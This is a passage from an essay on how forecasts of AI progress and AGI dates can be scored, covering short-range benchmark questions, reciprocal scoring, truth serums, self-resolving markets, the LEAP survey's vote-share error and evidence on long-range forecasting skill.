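Questions on varied topics can show whether a forecaster leans one way. Cotra found that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue, so questions on only one of these topics would have made her look bullish or bearish in general.

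Spreading questions over several years helps most. If questions about the same year have a correlation of 0.1, 200 questions about one year give less information than 10 independent ones, while 40 questions in each of five years give as much as about 41. This generously assumes that years are independent, when one fast year may well follow another. Even under that assumption, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take 54 years at 40 questions a year. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about nine years, so in practice a record can identify only large differences in skill.

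The forecasters also need to answer at the same time. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the 2025 survey was open, and Epoch AI reports that o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, from 2% to 24%. People who answered after the announcement had an advantage unrelated to skill. Binksmith and colleagues therefore compare the forecasts made before the announcement with those made after it.

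A large lead after one year is still mostly luck. Suppose the true gaps between forecasters have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and one forecaster beats another by 0.05 on 40 questions with a correlation of 0.1. Luck alone has a standard deviation of 0.15/√8.2, or 0.052. The best estimate of the true gap is then

0.05 × 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.052²) ≈ 0.006,

about an eighth of the lead.

### Why a good benchmark forecaster can be wrong about dates

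Even a perfect measure of short-range skill might not identify the forecasters with the most accurate dates for long-range milestones. A date based on benchmarks combines a forecast of when AI will reach a certain score with a forecast of how long after that the milestone will arrive.

Suppose Ines and Tom both expect AI to reach the top score on a benchmark at the end of 2028. Ines thinks the remaining obstacles will take two more years, so her median is 2030, while Tom thinks they will take 22 years, so his is 2050. If their benchmark forecasts are identical, they will get the same score even over 440 benchmark questions.

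A forecaster can predict a late date for a milestone without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because she may think that benchmarks reveal little about how close the milestone is. Epoch AI describes a disagreement of this kind between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, and calls it a crucial difference between their timelines.

Lifland helped develop the "benchmarks plus gaps" argument, which estimates when AI will reach the top score on a set of research tasks, then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work. The argument can lead to later forecasts as well as earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes Kokotajlo citing it in February 2025 as his main reason for moving his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028.

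The size of the gaps is a matter of judgment. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that when they began writing the scenario, Kokotajlo felt AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so the main job left was to train it for those.

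Erdil argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and he prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that jobs that can be done from home pay roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he gives full automation within ten years only about a 30% chance. A question about Nvidia's revenue therefore tests part of his reasoning, while a question about a coding benchmark tests almost none of it.

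Neither man's position is unusual. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three people who helped write the AI 2027 scenario agree with two prominent critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, but they disagree about how much. The critics think that even superhuman performance on a coding benchmark wouldn't show that AI can start replacing software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that using benchmarks to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs is a fundamentally flawed approach. Its example is OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark that hundreds of experts helped build from realistic work tasks.

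Accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence about whose date is right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the people in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence, which "would naively indicate" that it is on track for 2030. That inference is weak because, as the same post reports, people with later dates performed about as well.

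Short-range questions are more useful when they address the disagreement itself. Forecasters disagree, for example, about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project expects this. Erdil wrote in 2025 that he did not expect a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against his view, though Mother Jones reports that the company redacted the most important evidence. The effect was also larger than the AI Futures Project had expected by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as moving his median for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Erdil's essay gives no probability for a speed-up of this size, so he and the AI Futures Project cannot be scored on it.

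Skill at short-range questions may also fail to carry over because long-range forecasting calls for a different kind of reasoning. People with opposite theories of AI may all extrapolate the same trends over a single year and get similar scores, but those trends can break over decades. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who wrongly predicted in 2013 that computerization would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. One-year questions hardly test reasoning from first principles, which the essay contrasts with Frey and Osborne's approach. Its example is Ray Kurzweil, who combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the expected growth of computer power and predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

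### How to test whether skill carries over

The direct test is to score the same people at one, five and ten years. On a single day, each participant would give probabilities for many events that might happen by each deadline, with a similar mix of subjects for all three. The organizers would then check whether the people with the best one-year scores also had the best scores at five and ten years. They would have to grade the original forecasts, not later revisions.

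Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between one-year and ten-year scores would take about 85 people, which a panel the size of LEAP could easily supply. But luck lowers the measured correlation. If it accounts for half of the variation in each set of scores, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as 0.3.

A single panel could also make carry-over look stronger than it is. If AI progress stays unexpectedly fast for a decade, people who tend to predict fast progress will score well at all three deadlines, just as the 70% forecaster did in the fast year. To guard against this, the organizers would need to start new panels in different years and include questions on subjects other than AI.

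The main drawback is the wait for scores. A panel that started at the end of 2026 would have its five-year scores at the end of 2031 and its ten-year scores at the end of 2036. Ines gives the milestone a 55% chance of arriving before the end of 2031 and a 77% chance of arriving before the end of 2036.

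## Scoring forecasters against one another

The ten-year panel described above would not have its last scores until the end of 2036. Researchers can grade a forecast much sooner by comparing it with other people's forecasts, which are available as soon as everyone has answered. They call such measures *intersubjective*.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback is slow and few short-run events are good proxies for the long-run outcome. They want to keep the usual accuracy scores and add tests of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments, which could cover long-range scenarios and questions that nobody will ever resolve, such as how insightful an explanation is. They add that even modest gains, confined to planning one to five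 years ahead, would save a massive number of lives in expectation.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The best-developed method is *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organizers recruit people with strong records in earlier tournaments and divide them into two groups that forecast the same question but cannot communicate with each other. The organizers then find each group's median and award larger prizes to people whose forecasts have a smaller squared distance from the *other* group's median.

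If the five members of one group give a milestone a 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050, their median is 40%. A member of the other group who said 45% has a squared distance of 0.0025 from that median, and one who said 75% has a squared distance of 0.1225. The organizers can pay both of them the same day, 24 years before the deadline.

Neither of them knew the other group's median, so each had to guess it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why the truth might be a good guess. If all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. The argument depends heavily on that expectation, as an example in the original paper shows.

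Anna, Bob and Charlie have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They don't know one another's strategies. If all three answers match, each wins a large prize. Otherwise, nobody wins.

If all three players answer 0, 100 million or 500 million together, none of them wants to switch, because switching alone would forfeit the prize. So there are three equilibria, and players gain no more from the careful answer, 500 million, than from the other two. The organizers can't point the players towards 500 million either, since the organizers are trying to find out that number.

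Karger and colleagues add some assumptions to single out the careful answer. Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one player does, but not necessarily which one. The prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone believes that players who do the work will reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by answering 500 million. Karger and colleagues conclude that the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to give that answer, even with a million players.

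That claim is too strong. Suppose Bob and Charlie both answer 0 while Anna answers 500 million. Nobody wins, but if Bob alone switched to 500 million, he still wouldn't match Charlie and would have done the modeling for nothing. Charlie is in the same position, so neither has a reason to switch. The version that pays by distance from a median has a similar weakness, because one forecaster like Anna can't shift the median by herself. If eleven members of a group of twelve answer 0, the median is 0, and the other group does best by answering 0 too. Honest forecasting pays only if people expect most of the other group to be honest, which is a good reason to recruit forecasters who have shown that they take accuracy seriously.

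A second model in the paper shows how the prize can increase effort. Each forecaster receives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the true answer, with variance 1/e, where e is her effort. She cares about being right, with weight α, and the prize makes her care about being close to the average forecast, with weight π. Her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about the average, so she reports it. With many forecasters, her expected loss is (α + π)/e plus the cost of her effort. If effort costs c per unit, the loss is smallest at

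e = √[(α + π)/c].

If a prize makes a forecaster care three times as much about matching the other forecasters as about being right (π = 3α), her effort doubles and the variance of her estimate halves.

### What happened when people tried it

Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people for their main experiment in June 2021 through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. They excluded 195 who rushed, failed basic checks or gave logically impossible forecasts. The remaining 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York City, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

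The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In one, the five people whose forecasts best fitted the outcomes would win $100 each. In another, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The researchers told the control group that nobody would score their forecasts and that a lottery would decide the prizes.

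| Condition | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are medians on a standardized scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better. On the central forecast, the paper's primary measure, reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40). Across all five percentiles, however, reciprocal scoring did worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03).

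The five-percentile result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. A forecaster would score best by entering the same number five times, so giving an honest range makes the score worse. On eight of the ten questions, the typical range was wider in the reciprocal condition than in the condition scored against outcomes, and on the other two it was the same. The central forecasts are the better evidence, and they favor the method.

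But the experiment doesn't show that reciprocal scoring works at long range. Participants were forecasting less than four weeks ahead, with a link to past data for every question. The panel they had to match was competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which a panel forecasting 2050 couldn't do on a useful timescale. The instructions also told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 methods, Lehmann (2024) points out that participants had a stronger reason to be truthful than if they had been predicting a group no better than themselves. He considers the design closer to *proxy scoring*, which grades forecasts against a trusted stand-in for the truth.

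The second study used two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. In the summer of 2020 they spent two weeks forecasting US deaths from COVID-19, both under existing conditions and under 13 hypothetical policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under most of those policies, but the forecasts of total deaths can be checked. For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths, and the actual count was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, but the count was already close to 317,000 by the end of September, above even the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000. So two teams can agree closely about which policies are best while their members badly underestimate the problem the policies are meant to solve.

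### Truth serums and self-resolving markets

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, also does without the outcome. As Lehmann explains, it asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else's answers will be distributed. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Its score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share),

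where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn something for predicting the distribution well.

This can reward honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose all experts know that either 60% or 20% of them privately expect AI to automate remote work by 2040, and that the two cases are equally likely. An expert who expects it should assign a 75% probability to the 60% figure, since she is more likely to hold this view if it is common. She will predict that 50% of experts will say yes, while an expert who doesn't expect it will predict 33%. She therefore expects others to underestimate how common her view is. If everyone else is honest, she can expect to score +0.11 by saying yes and −0.19 by saying no. An expert with the opposite view can expect +0.05 from an honest no and −0.28 from a false yes.

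The serum rewards people for reporting the view they hold, whether or not it is right. It needs answers in categories, so a date forecast would have to become a choice such as "by 2040" or "later". It also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs, but Lehmann notes that people's priors in published datasets are often very different.

Most experiments on the serum tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the formula, so they mainly test whether people believe this. The assurance does seem to help. In one study, people making hypothetical pledges said they would donate 77% of their earnings without the assurance and 47% with it. People who really had to pay gave 44%.

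Scoring people against their peers can also encourage false reports when they understand the payments. In a 2014 experiment with a related method, participants played a simple game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less honest than participants who received a flat fee. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using any of these mechanisms in practice.

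*Self-resolving prediction markets* make collusion of this kind less attractive. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that forecasters enter one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then enters her own probability. After every entry the market closes with some small, fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the market from p to q receives

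r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Someone who moves the market from 40% to 50% gains 0.06 if the final forecast is 60%, and loses 0.02 if it is 40%. If everybody enters the same number, nobody moves the market, so nobody earns anything from the formula.

The last few traders receive a flat fee instead. Without that rule, a trader near the end could profit by entering an exaggerated forecast that misleads the person who sets the final one. When several other people trade in between, each adding her own information, the exaggeration has little effect on the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough people trade in between, though the proof assumes that traders are fully rational, share a prior and have information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. They call for empirical tests.

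The independence assumption is doubtful for AI forecasts. Many forecasters have read the same METR results and company announcements, so ten more traders may add little that the first one didn't know. The final forecast would then be a much poorer substitute for the truth than the proof requires.

### Three objections

Any method that rewards people for matching others discourages them from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game that rewards two players for giving a photo the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species. Similarly, an AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model might privately give a milestone a 70% chance. If she expects the other group's median to be 40%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 40%.

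Karger and colleagues reply that large teams who share what they find will miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one member's discovery won't move the median of 50 forecasts unless she persuades many of the others. And each outsider's chance of finding a well-kept company secret may be close to zero. Even in the pandemic study, three of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards gave private information as a reason for reporting something other than their true beliefs.

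Reciprocal scoring also rewards a bias that both groups share. If everyone's estimate in the effort model above is too low by the same amount, the average forecast is too low by that amount, and the prize encourages people to work hard at estimating the wrong number. In the pandemic study, a member who had correctly forecast more than 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned a much worse score on that question than one who wrote 110,000.

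The reply is that organizers should choose forecasters known to be well calibrated, so that nobody has reason to expect a biased median. That is reasonable for questions about next year, but forecasters' records come almost entirely from short-range questions, so relying on them for a milestone decades away means assuming that short-range skill carries over. Reciprocal scoring was supposed to help with long-range questions, where we can't check that assumption.

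The agreement the method produces is also weak evidence of accuracy. Karger and colleagues present the 0.83 correlation as strong convergence, but they had offered each team's members money to match the other team. Suppose Ines gives the milestone a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, Tom gives it 15%, and both join such a tournament. Each expects the other group's median to be 45% and moves halfway towards it, so Ines reports 60% and Tom reports 30%. The gap between their forecasts has halved, though neither has learned anything about AI or changed their mind.

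In defense of the method, the two pandemic teams couldn't talk to each other, so they could match only by reasoning in similar ways. Careless guessing would not have produced a correlation of 0.83. But forecasters may reason alike because they have read the same things, and these ones drew on published epidemiological models and news stories. In the survey afterwards, seven of the 19 also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. A better test would put the same questions to a third group with no reward for matching anyone, then compare the spread of its forecasts with the teams'. That would remove the incentive to match, although people might still herd to protect their reputations.

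### Asking a panel whether AGI exists

LEAP, the expert panel introduced earlier, uses its members' opinions to settle a question about AGI. A survey in April and May 2026 asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

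The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. People could argue for years over whether a system meets these criteria, so it helps to have named the judges in advance.

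Unlike reciprocal scoring, forecasting a panel's opinion doesn't produce an early grade. Forecasters have to wait for the panel, because its opinion should depend on the AI systems that exist by then. A forecast of the panel's opinion also differs slightly from a forecast of AGI. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2040, followed by three years of argument, should answer 2043.

LEAP's first report confused these two kinds of forecast. In 2025 the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake.

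An example adapted from titotal's post shows how much this can matter. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. On average she expects a vote share of

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the best answer if the organizers score by squared error, as titotal reports that LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the median of the two possibilities. So her answer could be 36% or 20%, although her belief about AI progress is 23% in both cases.

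It is also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions were more than three pages long and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster later admitted he had misread the question.

The LEAP team changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP and co-wrote both the reciprocal scoring and self-resolving market papers, defended the question. He argued that a direct question would be impossible to score objectively because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also said that it is useful to know what a stubborn expert thinks his peers will say, and that the error had no large effect on the report's findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

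His point about scoring is good, but it doesn't make a vote share a probability. As titotal notes, a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel could give the same answer as one who thinks the panel chooses at random. Titotal's sensible remedy is to ask people directly how likely rapid progress is and, separately, what the panel will say. The organizers can score the second answer, and readers can use the first to learn what experts believe.

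### Predicting other experts' views on digital minds

Some questions about AI may never have an agreed outcome to score. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. But in 2050 people may still disagree about whether any computer has subjective experience.

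The survey also asked respondents to predict their peers' forecasts of when digital minds will arrive and how many members of the public will believe in them. Caviola and Saad then compared respondents' accuracy in predicting their peers with their own forecasts about digital minds. If the most accurate respondents also had distinctive views, readers might want to give those views extra weight.

Using peer accuracy this way is a problem because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If every respondent guessed that the group's median matched her own answer, the people with the most typical views would look like the best predictors. Giving them more weight would then mostly reproduce the median, without showing that it was right. Scores also depend on which experts are surveyed. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely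 or important, so a respondent could score well just by knowing what that group tends to think.

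## The case that long-range AI forecasts cannot be usefully scored

Some critics think AGI forecasts may be as hard to score as forecasts of digital minds, and that readers would learn more from examining the reasoning behind a predicted date than from trying to score it.

Sarma and colleagues make a moderate version of this case in an April 2026 review for RAND, an American policy research organization. The review synthesizes published work and contains no new data, and language models drafted most of its text under the team's direction. The team argues that because no AGI forecast has resolved, readers have to rely on poor substitutes for a track record. AI researchers know the subject but mostly have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but mostly lack expertise in AI, and there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.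 A few small teams built the models behind the most influential dates, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Some of these models depend on quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

Sarma and colleagues still want people to make forecasts, but they want governments to treat an early AGI date as a scenario to prepare for, much as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want agencies to decide in advance what evidence should change their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without human help or automating more than half of AI research. Under their proposal, independent teams would test the assumptions of influential models, and forecasters would say how their dates depend on policy.

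### Why the outcome may never get a clean ruling

AI milestones are hard to define well enough for a question about them to resolve cleanly. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) tried to solve this by requiring a single AI system to pass four concrete tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a commentator on AI, posted a tally of the tests AI had passed, summarized in Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

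| Test | What the question requires | System credited in the tally |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass as human in a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) | Score at least 90% on a robust version | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics (a US college admission exam) | Reach the 75th percentile of students from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
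| *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms from the screen images, with less than 100 hours of play | None |

The question has not resolved, and the median Metaculus forecast is that it will resolve in September 2027. Even the three passes in the tally are doubtful under the question's rules, because they came from three different systems. A current model may well be able to pass all three tests, but outsiders usually can't check how many SAT exams were in a company's training data.

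It was also hard to foresee which test would delay the resolution. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the AI fail. Three years later, only the video game test remained unmet in the tally.

A forecaster can predict AI progress well and still score badly on a question about it. Suppose that in 2020 Mara expected language models to become good at conversation and mathematics within a few years, and gave the question an 80% chance of resolving positively by the end of 2025. Joel expected language models to stall and gave it 10%. The question did not resolve positively by then, so Mara's log score is ln 0.20 = −1.61, worse than Joel's ln 0.90 = −0.11, even though she predicted AI progress more accurately.

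Mara mistakenly treated the question as if it were only about ability. For it to resolve, someone also has to run the tests under the right conditions and persuade Metaculus to accept the result. Suppose she thought there was a 90% chance that the abilities would exist by 2025 and, if they did, a 40% chance that anyone would demonstrate them by then. She should have entered 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, which would have given her a score of −0.45. Good forecasters make this adjustment, but their scores then partly reflect how well they predict the habits of AI companies and question administrators.

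Scoring the four tests separately would help. Suppose Mara gave AI a 90% chance of passing each test by the end of 2025, Joel gave each 20%, and we accept Mollick's tally. Mara's four log scores add up to −2.6 and Joel's to −5.1, so she now leads, as she should. The four results are correlated, so her lead is weaker evidence than the same lead on four independent questions would be.

More precise rules can't remove every dispute, because small choices about a test can change the result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the organization's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays, and 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns. A question about whether any model would pass 85% in 2026 could resolve either way, depending on whether its author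 had thought to specify the software.

Loosely defined questions are even harder to score. When OpenAI released that model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Anyone who forecast "AGI by 2026" without defining AGI can now claim to have been right, and critics can just as easily claim the forecast was wrong.

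Some researchers think the concept of human-level AI is itself flawed. As Sarma and colleagues explain, AI can be expert at one task and fail at an apparently easier one, so there may be no single level of ability that crosses a threshold on a particular date. They answer that a milestone requiring human-level performance on *every* task is still coherent, however uneven AI's abilities are on the way there. Its date is hard to forecast, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could master the rest soon or be stuck on them for decades, but people can still score the forecast afterwards.

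### How much skill forecasters have shown beyond ten years

Even with perfect questions, scoring would be of little use if nobody had any skill at long-range forecasting. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay about a forecasting tournament, takes roughly this view. It compares the participants' long-range forecasts to opinion polls and argues that the number of intermediate events a forecaster has to get right grows exponentially with the time horizon.

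That argument is too broad, because a forecaster often doesn't need to predict the intermediate events. Many different paths lead to the same outcome. Engineers can use a hill's slope and soil to estimate how quickly the risk of a house sliding down it grows, even though they can't say when that will happen. Whether AI is predictable in this way is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on long-range forecasts of any kind.

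Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one from a team experienced in such work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The new study found two sources for this number, but they disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

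Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody could check their calibration. Muehlhauser usually couldn't compare the forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending a trend, so he couldn't tell whether the correct ones had been difficult to make. As far as he could find, the organizers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check the results.

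This review shows only that past exercises were too badly designed to tell us whether long-range forecasting works, though skeptics sometimes cite it as evidence that such forecasting fails. Muehlhauser also re-examined the claim, based on earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that experts' accuracy declines towards chance within five years. He found that it did decline, but by less than he had expected. Very few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts and none of his 25-year ones had come due when those results appeared.

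In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and another 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. People counted as experts if they worked on the subject in question.

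They compared everyone with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability, the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
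| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, experts and non-experts both beat the two rules, on nuclear weapons and on borders. The nuclear experts were clearly the best. On average they gave a 72% probability to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference on borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

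The study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but it rests on changes in the nuclear status of only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues find the experts' advantage highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases. Because the same three countries account for every change, the effective number of cases is much smaller. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country and could not give a probability between 0% and 10%, which makes their success more impressive but the measurements cruder.

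Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions in a calm period of history. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and a forecaster in 1997 could see which countries had weapons programs. AI has changed quickly, and forecasters can't estimate how often an AI milestone arrives by looking at a set of similar countries. Their study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead can sometimes work, but it gives no reason to trust a particular date for AGI.

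The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war are a closer parallel, because they concern a single event that had not happened by the grading date. The nuclear experts gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others gave it 18%, so the experts scored better. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. The experts' better score also doesn't help with the more distant future, because the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 (40% and 42%).

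Some direct evidence comes from a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, cited by Sarma and colleagues. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who did the analysis, could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Most of the 95 were informal guesses with vague targets, though, so the result may not apply well to people who publish probabilities for a defined milestone.

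### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that early dates attract money and talented people, which may bring the milestone closer, but also attract regulators, who may delay it. Their example of the first effect is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to use it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. His forecast was very accurate, but it is hard to say how much of that accuracy came from foresight.

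A proper scoring rule can also fail to reward honesty when a forecast influences the outcome. Suppose a famous forecaster publishes a probability F that a milestone will arrive by 2035, and the publicity changes the true chance to 0.2 + 0.7F. If she publishes 67%, her forecast will be correct after people react to it, because the true chance will also be 67%. Her expected Brier score would be 0.22. If she exaggerates and publishes 100%, the true chance rises to 90% and her expected score improves to 0.10.

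No real forecaster has that much influence. If the true chance were 0.6 + 0.05F, the honest forecast would be 63% and the best-scoring one 64%, so forecasters would have little temptation to misreport. The effect is more of a problem for the field as a whole, since thousands of forecasts of an early date may together move investment and policy even if no single one does.

Many forecasters give dates that assume no government or company deliberately slows AI down. If one does, the forecast is void and can't be scored. That is a real possibility, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown in research. Prediction markets also void conditional questions when the condition fails, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that they then have to refund everyone's money.

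When a forecast assumes no slowdown and one occurs, yearly scoring can still count the years before it. But suppose Ines and Tom both make such forecasts, and a slowdown begins at the end of 2030, when Tom leads by 1.9 to 1. Later years don't count, so his lead is permanent, even if the milestone would have arrived just a year later without the slowdown.

This would matter less if slowdowns came at random. Governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly, so the voided forecasts will tend to be those where the early dates were about to come true. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 50 of them AI is on course to reach the milestone by 2035. Governments stop it in 30 of those 50 and don't intervene in the other 50. Forecasts are scored only in the remaining 70 futures, and the milestone arrives in 20 of those, or 29%. Someone who correctly gives AI a 50%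 chance of reaching the milestone by 2035 without intervention will, on average, score worse than someone who says 29%.

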